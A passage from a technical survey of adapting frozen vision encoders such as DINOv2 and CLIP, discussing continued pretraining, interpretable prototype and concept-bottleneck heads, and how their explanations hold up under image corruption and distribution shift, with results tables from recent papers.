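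Staying close to the original model is less useful when that model performs poorly. On iWildCam, where CLIP scored only 11.0, WiSE-FT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning even with the best value of t (0.8). With equal weights, its score fell to 30.8. SAE-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.5 points, but its score varied by about 1.6 points between training runs, so the lead is uncertain. A dictionary built from the original features could also hurt performance on micrographs or PET scans if the task needs features the encoder never learned.

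### Continued pretraining

A developer with many unlabeled images can resume the encoder's pretraining on them before training a head or fine-tuning. In *MedDINOv3*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with DINOv3 (ViT-B) and 3.87 million CT slices. They started with DINOv2's objectives, then added the objective that preserves similarities among patch tokens, and finished with larger images. They then fine-tuned the encoder to outline 15 abdominal organs in the AMOS22 dataset. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

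| Change | Dice score |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 78.39% |
| Start from DINOv3 | 81.35% |
| Give the decoder three earlier layers as well as the last | 83.45% |
| Enlarge the input from 640 to 896 pixels | 85.51% |
| Continue pretraining on CT, first stage | 86.58% |
| Second stage, preserving patch similarities | 86.54% |
| Third stage, larger images | 87.38% |

Reading several layers of the unadapted DINOv3 and enlarging its input added 4.16 points, which put it slightly ahead of nnU-Net (84.81%). Continued pretraining added another 1.87 points.

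The gain from continued pretraining may also be overstated. Li and colleagues took their slices from 16 public datasets, including all four on which they evaluated the system. If any slices came from the test scans, the encoder had already learned from test images, though without their labels. They also split each dataset into training and test scans only once. Because they fine-tuned the encoder in every row, the experiment doesn't show whether continued pretraining improves frozen features.

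Tang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested frozen and fine-tuned encoders in *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research*. They took a ViT-S pretrained on ImageNet with the original DINO method and continued its pretraining on a million random Google Street View images. The tasks were to recognize neighborhood features, with at least a few thousand labeled images for each task. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, in percent.

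| Task | Frozen, before | Frozen, after | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streetlights | 78.64 | 75.42 | 80.81 | 81.45 |
| Housing type | 51.92 | 48.49 | 74.20 | 77.86 |
| Greenery | 69.51 | 67.26 | 82.15 | 83.37 |
| Sidewalks | 69.83 | 68.32 | 86.05 | 86.60 |

Continued pretraining made the frozen features worse on all four tasks, but it helped on all four when the researchers also fine-tuned the encoder. The results were similar for Vision Mamba, a network that processes patches in sequence instead of comparing them all with attention. Its frozen features got worse on three tasks and better on the fourth, sidewalks, and its fine-tuned scores rose on all four.

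Some of these differences are small. The streetlight test has only 322 images with a streetlight, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The consistent direction of the differences is stronger evidence than any single drop. Freezing the encoder lowered scores far more than the extra pretraining did. It lowered the housing type score by 22 points even before the encoder had been trained on any street images.

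Tang and colleagues suggest that the raw street images are more cluttered and more varied in quality than the images in the labeled tasks. A frozen encoder would then keep features that don't suit the tasks, while fine-tuning could correct them. But the labeled images seem to come from Street View too, so the two sets shouldn't differ much. The improvement after fine-tuning fits this explanation, but it would fit almost any account in which the new features work poorly when frozen but are a good starting point for fine-tuning.

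They also suggest that long training on uncurated images made the encoder rely on common backgrounds. They observed that earlier versions of the encoder gave better frozen features, but provide no figures. In a second round of pretraining, fine-tuned results got worse with more training. However, that round also used different crops, a larger batch and a different learning rate, so the data don't isolate the effect of training length.

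Another possible cause, which the study didn't test, is that DINO trains the encoder to match different crops of the same image. In an ImageNet photograph, two crops often show parts of the same object, but in a street scene one may contain a streetlight and the other only road. Matching them would teach the encoder to ignore the streetlight. Repeating the experiment with crops that always overlap on the labeled object would help test this.

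Images from the right domain are therefore not enough by themselves, as the kidney study also shows. VoCo, an encoder pretrained without labels on 160,000 CT scans, reached an AUC of only 0.532 after fine-tuning, about the same as a network with random starting weights (0.541). SuPreM, pretrained on far fewer scans but with organ labels, reached 0.768. The team trained all three encoders at a tenth of the head's learning rate to protect SuPreM's features, which may have held back the other two.

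### Choosing a method

With few labels, LoRA or an adapter is usually a safer first choice than full fine-tuning, but there is no fixed number of labels at which full fine-tuning becomes better. It did badly with 5,123 images in the forensics test but was the best strategy with 6,163 lung nodule patches. The learning rate, the encoder and the difficulty of the task also matter, so it is better to compare both on held-out patients or sites when resources allow. If the original encoder already does fairly well on the task, averaging the weights after fine-tuning takes almost no extra compute and may help under a deployment shift.

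Continued pretraining is worth considering when the developer has a very large unlabeled collection and plans to fine-tune afterward. The two studies above used one million and 3.87 million images, so they don't show how much a clinic with 20,000 scans would gain. Neighboring CT slices also look alike, so 3.87 million slices are less varied than the same number of unrelated images. If the encoder has to stay frozen after continued pretraining, the developer should compare probes on the old and new versions before switching.

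The choice also depends on whether the encoder's existing tasks must keep working. LoRA and adapters are the safest option if each task can run separately, because removing the added weights restores the original encoder exactly. If a single pass through the encoder has to serve both old and new tasks, WiSE-FT or SAE-FT is a better fit. Both kept CLIP's original CIFAR-100 head working at least as well as before, while ordinary fine-tuning made it worse. Continued pretraining changes the features for every task, so the developer would have to retest all the existing heads and probably retrain them.

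## Interpretable heads on frozen encoders

A linear probe on DINOv2 (ViT-B) has 768 weights for each class, but few of the features they apply to correspond to something a person could name, so the weights don't explain why the system called a bird a blackbird. Researchers have therefore designed heads that build each answer from a short list of parts or concepts. Frozen encoders suit this work because the features stay fixed, and all the learning for the task happens in a head small enough to inspect. Such a head can show which features produced an answer, but not how the encoder computed them.

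### Matching patches to prototypes

A prototype model scores an image by how closely its patches match learned example parts (prototypes). Most earlier prototype models trained the encoder along with the prototypes. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) instead froze the encoder and trained only a head, ProtoFM, with about 1.3 million parameters.

ProtoFM starts with 300 prototypes, each of them a vector. A small network maps every patch token into the same space, and the head computes the cosine similarity between each patch and each prototype. For prototype n, it averages the few highest similarities in the image to get a presence score hₙ. The score for a class is

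Σₙ wₙhₙ,

where each class has its own weights wₙ, none of them negative. Suppose a species has a weight of 3 on a prototype for red breasts and 2 on one for short beaks. An image with presence scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gets 2.7 + 1.0 = 3.7, and the breast accounts for 73% of the total. The explanation lists these contributions and marks the patches that match each prototype.

Training on class labels alone doesn't make each prototype represent one kind of part, so Turbé and colleagues also trained the head to assign a patch to the same prototype in two altered copies of an image, and to group patches with similar features in the frozen encoder. Another objective removes prototypes that contribute little. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, this left 74 prototypes, about six of which contribute to a typical prediction.

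With DINOv2, ProtoFM reached 86.3% on CUB, 92.4% on Stanford Cars (196 car models) and 95.1% on a set of cat and dog breeds. The published linear probes used for comparison scored 89.6%, 88.2% and 96.2%. ProtoFM's lead on cars depends on the choice of probe, since a linear probe on DINOv2's CLS token reached 93.2% in *DisParQ*.

Prototypes can also expose possible shortcuts. On CUB, one of ProtoFM's prototypes mostly matched people in the photographs, and another matched text such as signatures. A linear probe might rely on the same cues without anyone noticing.

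### Five features per class

*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) uses a head in which each class depends on only a few features. A four-layer MLP turns each patch token into 512 new features, and the head averages each feature over all patches. An ordinary linear layer first learns to classify from these averages. An optimization program then selects 50 of the 512 features and assigns exactly five of them to each class. It favors features that track the class, differ from one another and respond to small regions. The MLP then trains again with the assignment fixed, so that the features adapt to it.

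The final score for a class is the sum of its five features, each with a weight of 1. Each feature is an average over patches, so the score also splits exactly into contributions from each patch. Two species can share most of their features and still be easy to compare. For example, Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features, and the one that distinguishes Brewer's blackbird responds to the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two species apart.

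Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how much of an explanation falls on the bird. For each patch p, they added up the predicted class's features, multiplied by their weights, to get a value Eₚ. They set Mₚ to 1 for patches on the bird or right next to it, and to 0 elsewhere. Their measure, which they call plausibility, is

Σₚ EₚMₚ / Σₚ Eₚ,

averaged over the training images. The table gives all results in percent, with DINOv2 (ViT-B) as the frozen encoder.

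| Head | Accuracy, CUB | Accuracy, Cars | Plausibility, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the CLS token | 87.9 | 91.7 | 42.6 |
| MLP on patch tokens, all 512 features | 78.1 | 92.9 | 32.7 |
| DINO-QPM, 50 features, 5 per class | 88.3 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| DINO-QPM, 40 features, 4 per class | 88.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |

The sparse head was at least as accurate as this linear probe. However, its 0.4-point lead on CUB is uncertain, because the CLS probe in *DisParQ* scored 90.4%. Plausibility rose sharply partly because a training penalty on the total activation in the feature maps suppresses responses in the background.

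Only the last step of DINO-QPM is easy to inspect. It consists of 1,000 assignments (200 classes with five features each), while the MLP beneath it has roughly 11 million weights. The features also have no names, so a user has to infer from the maps what each one represents.

### Concept scores from CLIP

A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts such as "red breast" or "webbed feet", then predicts the class from those scores alone. CLIP makes such models easier to build because it maps images and text into the same space. A language model can write the list of concepts, and CLIP's text encoder turns each one into a vector. Each concept's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the image's vector z. A linear layer then turns the concept scores into class scores, and its weights show how much each concept counts for or against each class.

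The names can be misleading. If z and the concept vectors have length 1, the concept scores are Tz, where T has one row per concept, and the class scores are

W(Tz) = (WT)z.

This is a linear probe on z. In CLIP's ViT-B model, z has 512 numbers, so with 512 linearly independent concept vectors, WT can equal any linear probe, even if the concepts are random words. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the named concepts are the right ones. A short list of concepts, or a layer whose weights are mostly zero, does restrict what the head can compute.

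*DisParQ* collects ImageNet results for eight trained concept models on CLIP (ViT-B/16). The results range from 70.5% to 79.5%, compared with 80.2% for an ordinary linear probe. Five of the eight models score concepts only for the image as a whole, so they don't show where a concept appears.

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, used DINOv2 instead of CLIP and tested whether the evidence for a concept comes from the right part of a bird. An ordinary concept bottleneck was 90.06% accurate on CUB but scored only 15.63% on this test. A version built on part prototypes was 88.18% accurate and scored 47.04%, though the evidence for many of its concepts still came from the wrong place.

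### Explanations that look right

An explanation can lie entirely on the bird and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't show what the model used. For example, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a version of DINO-QPM on the CLS token, then drew its maps by applying the same MLP to the patch tokens. The maps had a plausibility of 99.2%, higher than the standard version's 95.0%, although they played no part in the prediction. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the high score means less in this case.

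The linear probe's 42.6% has the same problem. The probe also receives only the CLS token, so a map over patches can't directly show how much it relied on the background. The head that uses all 512 features is a better comparison for DINO-QPM because it uses its maps to make predictions. Its plausibility was 32.7%.

Even a map used to compute the prediction shows only which patch tokens the head used. Self-attention mixes information between patches, so a token on a bird's wing can also carry information about the branch behind it. *DisParQ* acknowledges this limit for its part maps. A more direct test would replace the background and check whether the wing's features change.

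Turbé and colleagues ran a test of this kind on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with five parts. Researchers can remove a part and render the bird again, which avoids the unnatural holes left by deleting pixels from a photograph. In the table, "faithfulness" measures how well the explanation predicts the effect of removing single parts. "Distinguishing parts" measures whether the explanation assigns importance to the parts that separate one class from another, and "consistency" measures whether each prototype stays on the same part. All three have a maximum of 1.

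| Model | Faithfulness | Distinguishing parts | Consistency | Prototypes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 504 |
| ProtoFM | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 6 |

PIP-Net's prototypes would look excellent if judged by whether each one always marks the same part, but its explanations completely failed to identify the parts that distinguish the classes. ProtoFM had the best overall balance, though ProtoViT was slightly more faithful. The comparison doesn't show that freezing the encoder improves explanations, because the models also differ in their heads and training objectives.

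An explanation can also leave out too much. Turbé and colleagues note that prototype models usually display three or four prototypes, which often account for less than half of the class score. They recommend showing what share of the score the displayed prototypes explain.

### The same head on other encoders

DINO-QPM's results depend heavily on the encoder. Zimmermann and colleagues tried the same head on four frozen encoders and compared its accuracy on CUB with the cosine similarity between the average patch token and the CLS token. They used this similarity to estimate how much information the patch tokens hold about the whole image.

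| Frozen encoder | Accuracy, CUB | Similarity of patch average and CLS token |
|---|---|---|
| DINO (ViT-B) | 37.1% | 0.09 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-S) | 83.4% | 0.43 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B) | 88.3% | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L) | 86.5% | 0.02 |

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the largest DINOv2 does worse than the middle-sized one because its patch tokens contain too little global information, and that this also contributes to the older DINO's poor result. But ViT-L has the lowest similarity of all and still scores 49 points more than DINO, so this can't be the main reason for DINO's failure. They also point out that linear probes on DINO's CLS token do poorly on CUB. The smallest DINOv2 scored about the same with a linear probe as with the interpretable head, so its lower accuracy probably comes from the encoder rather than the head.

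A low similarity also doesn't prove that global information is missing, because the two kinds of token could hold the same information in different directions of feature space. If the explanation is right, the head would be harder to interpret, because it would need patch tokens that describe the whole image, and a map of such tokens gives less information about where the evidence is.

Accuracy and plausibility can also differ between versions of the same encoder. DINOv2 is available with or without registers, which are extra tokens where the network can store global information. Without them, it tends to store that information in patch tokens from uninformative areas, such as plain background. Using the version without registers lowered DINO-QPM's accuracy from 88.3% to 83.3% and its plausibility from 95.0% to 73.5%.

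*DisParQ* tests a wider range of encoders. It assigns every patch to one of 1,024 learned part concepts, with at most 16 per image, and records each part's appearance in a compact code. A small transformer then reconstructs the encoder's summary vector from this description. A linear probe on DINOv2's reconstructed vector reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% on the original vector.

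On PartImageNet, a set of photographs with labeled object parts, accuracy stayed within 2 points of a linear probe on the same encoder in six of seven configurations. Part quality varied much more. *DisParQ* labels each concept with the part it most often covers, then measures purity, the share of the objects' area where that label is right. Purity was 81.5% for DINOv2, 76.1% for DINOv3 and 68.7% for CLIP. These are single training runs, and the encoders' patch grids differ slightly, but the results show that an encoder can support accurate predictions and still give poorer part explanations.

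### What fine-tuning does to the parts

*DisParQ* also compares frozen and fine-tuned DINOv2 encoders in two prototype models, ProtoQuant and PIP-Net. The table gives percentages for the versions trained with class labels. Accuracy comes from a linear probe on the prototype scores. "Same part found" is the share of part regions whose closest match in another image is the same part.

| Model and encoder | Accuracy, CUB | Accuracy, PartImageNet | Purity, PartImageNet | Same part found, PartImageNet |
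|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, frozen | 84.9 | 87.8 | 71.7 | 62.6 |
| ProtoQuant, fine-tuned | 89.4 | 88.1 | 62.8 | 35.2 |
| PIP-Net, frozen | 88.8 | 87.2 | 37.1 | 51.5 |
| PIP-Net, fine-tuned | 90.0 | 88.2 | 22.1 | 29.1 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.5 points but made the parts much worse. One likely reason is that training on class labels rewards features that identify the species from any patch. A wing and a beak of the same species can then have similar features, which helps classification but makes the parts harder to tell apart. PIP-Net was an exception, as its concepts located the labeled points on CUB's birds more accurately after fine-tuning.

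Zhu and colleagues show that much of the damage is avoidable. They grouped frozen DINOv2 patch tokens into prototypes for each bird species and classified CUB images with 77.96% accuracy. They then fixed the prototypes and trained one new transformer block inserted into the encoder, leaving the encoder's original weights unchanged. Accuracy rose to 90.78%, but consistency, the share of prototypes that matched the same bird part across images, fell from 63.74% to 55.61%. When they added a penalty that keeps each patch token close to its assigned prototype, accuracy was 91.02% and consistency rose to 66.4%.

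### Birds, cars and pets

Nearly all of these tests use everyday subjects, mainly birds, cars and pets. DINOv2's training data includes many such photographs, so the pretraining gap is small and the encoder has probably learned features for wings and headlights. It may have no comparable features for the parts of a cell in an electron micrograph. CLIP's concept scores also require its text encoder to connect specialist terms to the right visual patterns.

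For the main medical test here, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, Turbé and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with RAD-DINO, an encoder for such images. ProtoFM reached an AUC of 0.861, compared with 0.884 for a linear probe on RAD-DINO. This suggests that a prototype head can work on medical images with a modest loss of accuracy, provided a suitable encoder exists. They report no X-ray result with DINOv2, so the test doesn't settle whether a general encoder would be good enough. They measured explanation quality on bird images.

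Those measurements would also be hard to repeat on many scientific images. Measuring plausibility requires an outlined object, but in a micrograph of a metal the relevant texture may fill the whole frame. A researcher can easily remove one part at a time from a computer-generated bird, but can't remove a lesion from a scan without deciding what healthy tissue would have looked like in its place.

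## What happens to explanations when the images shift

Most of the explanations described so far were for photographs similar to those the heads were trained on. When the images look different, an explanation can fail by misidentifying what the head used, or by accurately showing a concept score that is wrong for the image.

### Misreported reasons and false concepts

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both failures with concept bottlenecks that classify celebrity portraits as male or female. In one example, the score for "young" also reflects the name of a basketball team in the photograph, and the head treats that score as evidence for "male". The explanation mentions the person's age, but the useful information came from the team name, a problem researchers call leakage. In another example, the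 model detects a necktie that isn't there and counts it as evidence for "male", so the explanation correctly reports the head's reason even though that reason is false.

A faithfulness test can't detect the false necktie, because removing the necktie score lowers the score for "male", as the explanation implies. To find the error, someone has to compare the concept scores with the image.

Accuracy can't reveal false concepts either, because a head can do well even with random ones. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-100 in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). They then examined the concepts directly on Elements, a set of computer-drawn objects, each with a shape, a color and a texture. They froze a network trained on images with several objects and added a concept bottleneck to sort single objects into 36 classes.

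The bottleneck needed example images to learn what each concept looks like. When the examples were abstract patterns, the concept scores were 98% accurate on such patterns but 77% accurate on the single objects. The final head still classified every object correctly because it had learned to get the right class from wrong concept scores. When Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced it with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right, accuracy fell to 21%.

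The classifier-based distance between image sets described earlier could also be used to estimate this kind of error without concept labels for the new images. Its correlation with the actual concept errors was above 0.9, but the test compared only four sets of synthetic images. The distance may be less useful between photographs and medical scans, where it easily reaches its maximum.

### Corrupted photographs

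In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) fitted every part of three concept bottlenecks on clean images, then tested them on damaged images without changing anything. All three used a frozen CLIP (ViT-B/16). Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM start from concept names, while DCBM groups similar crops of training images and uses each group as a concept.

They applied ten corruptions at five levels of severity to ImageNet and to the CUB bird photographs. Four were standard (motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog), and the other six imitated problems such as dead pixels, missing rows and dirt on the lens. Each system processed every image both clean and corrupted. The table gives averages over the ten corruptions at the highest severity. The rank correlation compares the order of all the concepts before and after corruption, and 1 means the order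 did not change.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Images whose top concept changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DCBM | 70% | 27% | 91% | 0.41 |
| ImageNet, Label-free CBM | 75% | 35% | 83% | 0.48 |
| ImageNet, Post-hoc CBM | 72% | 32% | 82% | 0.48 |
| CUB, DCBM | 76% | 16% | 100% | 0.20 |
| CUB, Label-free CBM | 75% | 23% | 94% | 0.44 |
| CUB, Post-hoc CBM | 78% | 29% | 89% | 0.49 |

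CLIP's embeddings changed much less. The cosine similarity between embeddings of clean and corrupted images averaged 0.72 on ImageNet and 0.73 on CUB. Gaussian noise did the most damage, leaving ImageNet accuracy at 5% to 9%.

On average, fewer than two of the five highest concepts stayed in the top five, and rank correlations were low, so the order changed throughout the list of thousands. These changes are larger than a swap between two near-synonyms, which could be harmless.

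A small change in DCBM's scores can have a large effect, as it does for one photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo. DCBM has 2,048 concepts on ImageNet, and a softmax turns their scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the average score is only about 0.0005. Each concept's score also varies very little between clean images. The model therefore standardizes each score before the final layer by subtracting its average over clean images and dividing by its standard deviation.

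Random dead pixels lowered the score of the cockatoo's top concept from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The standard deviation for this concept was 0.00003, so the score fell by almost three standard deviations, from 4.4 to 1.6. The prediction changed to "American egret", although a person could still easily see the bird.

DCBM's scores always add up to 1 before standardization, so a monitor that checks their overall size would miss this. Their entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how evenly the total is spread over the concepts, regardless of which concept has which score. If "white feathers" and "long legs" swapped scores, the explanation would change but the entropy would stay the same. Even at the highest severity, the entropy changed by less than 0.001. Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the ranks instead, but that requires a clean copy of the image for comparison, which a system in use doesn't have.

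The softmax makes the reordering worse but isn't its only cause, since reordering also occurs in the two models that start from concept names, which have no softmax. The reordering doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. The next table compares the bottlenecks with a linear probe on the same CLIP embeddings at the middle severity. The last column shows how much accuracy on corrupted images rose when the researchers kept only the more stable concepts.

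| Dataset and head | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Gain from stable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 1.3 points |
| ImageNet, Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 1.1 points |
| ImageNet, Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 0.7 points |
| ImageNet, linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | – |
| CUB, DCBM | 75.8% | 35.1% | 9.5 points |
| CUB, Label-free CBM | 75.1% | 39.7% | 3.2 points |
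| CUB, Post-hoc CBM | 77.7% | 50.8% | 1.8 points |
| CUB, linear probe | 81.4% | 59.1% | – |

On ImageNet, the probe, which has no concept layer, lost 23 points, about as much as the bottlenecks did, so most of the loss there probably comes from damage to CLIP's features, even though their cosine similarity stayed fairly high. On CUB, the probe lost 22 points and the bottlenecks lost 27 to 41, so the concept layers probably added to the loss.

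To find the stable concepts, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each concept's score changed on average across all corruptions and severities. They removed the concepts that changed most and retrained the final layer on clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.5 points, except for Post-hoc CBM on CUB, where it fell by 1.6. Heads retrained on random selections of the same size never beat the original heads on corrupted images, so the gain came from choosing the right concepts rather than using fewer.

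DCBM's stable concepts were mostly large, sharp crops of whole objects, and its unstable ones were thin, low-resolution slivers. Even with the stable concepts, every bottleneck was less accurate than the linear probe on both clean and corrupted images. The study measured only how stable the concept scores were, not whether they were correct.

### Correcting concepts by hand

One advantage of concept bottlenecks is that a person can correct them. If an X-ray is noisy but still readable, a radiologist can overrule a wrong concept score, and the head then makes a new prediction. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that such corrections work poorly on unfamiliar images in several newer designs.

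The problem comes from a feature that helps on familiar ones. A list of concepts rarely contains everything the task needs, so some designs let extra information from the image reach the head. A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from image x for each concept, c⁺(x) for "present" and c⁻(x) for "absent". If p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, the head receives

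p c⁺(x) + (1 − p) c⁻(x).

A person who confirms the concept sets p to 1, and the head receives c⁺(x), which still depends on the image. If noise makes this vector unlike any from training, the head can give the wrong answer even after the person has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. An ordinary concept bottleneck has only one number per concept, so once a person has corrected them all, the head receives the same input for a noisy image as for a clean one.

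The researchers tested this on photographs of birds, animals, faces and everyday objects, using salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. On clean images from a version of CUB with only a quarter of its concepts, the CEM was 74.4% accurate and an ordinary bottleneck was 56.5% accurate, so the extra information was useful. On noisy images, correcting every concept returned the ordinary bottleneck to its clean accuracy, but the CEM remained much less accurate than on clean images.

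Their remedy, MixCEM, reduces the extra information when the model is unsure about a concept. It replaces c⁺(x) with

g⁺ + (1 − H(p)) r⁺(x),

where g⁺ is a learned vector that is the same for every image, and r⁺(x) carries the extra information. H(p) is the entropy of the prediction in bits, from 0 when the model is certain to 1 when p = 0.5. At p = 0.99, r⁺(x) has a weight of 0.92, and at p = 0.6 it has a weight of only 0.03. The vector for "absent" works the same way. Training also removes the extra information at random, so that the head learns to work without it.

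When images were noisy and concepts were corrected, MixCEM improved on the CEM by up to about 48%, with the largest improvement on an animal dataset reduced to a tenth of its concepts. Without corrections, the improvement was much smaller. On the reduced CUB dataset with noise in 5% of the pixels, MixCEM's accuracy was 29.7% and the CEM's was 24.1%, compared with over 74% for both on clean images.

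MixCEM also depends on the concept predictions becoming uncertain when the image is unfamiliar. If the model is confidently wrong, r⁺(x) keeps most of its weight. The person has to be able to recognize the concept in the damaged image. Extra information still reaches the head in ordinary use, so the list of concepts isn't a complete account of what the head used.

### Adapting the concepts without labels

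*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to update the bottleneck automatically, using unlabeled images from the new conditions. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds where the usual link between bird and background no longer holds in the test images. Post-hoc CBM on a frozen CLIP was 97.8% accurate under the training conditions but 32.0% accurate on the test images, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A linear probe on the same features scored 54.1%.

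The bottleneck's concept list contained nothing about the birds, so the head relied on concepts for land and water. The explanations showed this reliance, so a developer who read them before deployment could have anticipated the problem.

The method, CONDA, first gives each new image a provisional label. It uses either CLIP's match with the class names or a linear probe trained on the original images, whichever is more confident. It then adjusts the concept vectors so that the scores for each class are distributed as they were in training. Next, it adjusts the final layer to fit the provisional labels. Finally, it adds a few new concepts.

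On Waterbirds, CONDA raised accuracy from 32.0% to 60.7%. CLIP alone scored 61.1% by matching images to class names, so the adapted bottleneck was no more accurate than a system with no trained head. Three of the five added concepts described feathers, wings and beaks, according to an automatic labeling method. But the head had also partly replaced its old shortcut with the opposite one, so concepts for land now counted as evidence for "waterbird".

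Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. The accuracy of a bottleneck that learned its concepts in training, rather than taking them from a list of names, fell from 89.8% to 85.1% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 95.0% to 92.5% on tissue slides from a new hospital. In both cases, the bottleneck was already more accurate than the linear probe and the class-name matching that supplied the provisional labels, so it probably learned their mistakes. Moving the concept vectors can also make their original names less accurate, which is one reason CONDA penalizes large changes.

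### Sparse autoencoders on shifted images

The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier don't need a list of concepts in advance, because people or software name the dictionary entries afterward by looking at images that activate them. In the simplest version, the strengths s of the entries for a feature vector z, and the reconstruction ẑ, are

s = ReLU(Wz + b), ẑ = Ds + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and each column of D is a dictionary entry. Training minimizes

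‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ|sₖ|.

The second term pushes most strengths to zero.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested whether these strengths make good features under a deployment shift. They trained autoencoders on the features of ImageNet photographs, then trained linear classifiers on either the original features or the strengths. The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary ImageNet images and four shifted test sets.

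| Features | ImageNet | New photographs (V2) | Sketches | Difficult photographs (A) | Artistic renditions (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2, sparse | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP, sparse | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |

With DINOv2, the sparse features did better on three of the four shifts, including a gain of 3.6 points on difficult photographs, but lost almost 9 points on artistic renditions. Their average over the four shifts was 66.7%, compared with 67.6% for the original features. With sparse features, CLIP's average also fell slightly, and a ResNet did worse on every test set. Olson and colleagues present the three DINOv2 gains as evidence that sparse features generalize better, but acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the classifiers on the original features.

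These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the dictionary entries keep their meaning on sketches or paintings. Their meaning is hard to check even on ordinary photographs. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) gave a language model captions of image patches and an entry's response to each patch. The model guessed what the entry represents, then predicted its responses on other images. The researchers scored each entry by how closely the predictions matched its actual responses, and checked this method in a user study. Standard measures, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, didn't correlate with this score or with one another. A developer therefore can't assume that a dictionary's entries are still understandable because it still reconstructs shifted images well.

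*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric account of how a dictionary can fail. The features a model produces for its usual inputs vary mostly along a limited set of directions, and the dictionary learns to cover those directions. New inputs can produce features that vary along other directions. In the simplest case, the dictionary covers one direction and the new features lie at an angle θ to it. The dictionary then misses a fraction sin²θ of their squared length, which is 25% at 30° and 75% at 60°.

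With more directions, Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch by

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖,

where each Π is the matrix that projects a vector onto one set of directions, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They prove that the avoidable part of the projection error lies between (γ/2)Δ² and (β/2)Δ². Here γ and β depend on how strongly the new features vary in different directions. In the example with one direction, Δ² = 2 sin²θ.

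Their remedy rotates the dictionary toward the new directions and then refits it to about 2,000 unlabeled feature vectors, leaving the strengths of the entries unchanged. They tested faithfulness by removing the 32 most important entries and measuring the effect on the model's output. On prompts meant to provoke false answers, the full remedy raised the score for the language model GPT-2 from 0.74 to 0.96. Rotation alone reduced Δ to zero but lowered the score to 0.44, so a dictionary can cover the right directions and still give a poor explanation.

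Lim and colleagues tested their account on a small toy network and on language models, not on vision encoders. The mathematics applies to any feature vectors, but these tests don't show how far a change of microscope or hospital would rotate DINOv3's features.

### Concepts outside the pretraining images

Most of this evidence concerns deployment shifts, in which the encoders and heads started with familiar kinds of images and then noise, backgrounds or artistic styles changed. Choi and colleagues tested BiomedCLIP on tissue slides, where its pretraining gap was probably smaller than CLIP's would have been. Post-hoc CBM also lost no accuracy when the hospital changed (89.1% before and 89.7% after), so there was little damage to study.

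The closest tests of a wide pretraining gap use models that label concepts in images. Few datasets come with concept labels, so developers often use CLIP or a similar model to label the training images, then train the concept layer to reproduce those labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues tried this on Elements, a dataset of colored shapes on white backgrounds, which look very different from web photographs. The "fixed rule" column again shows accuracy when the class depends only on the meaning of the concepts. Guessing would give about 3%.

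| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 with its text encoder | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

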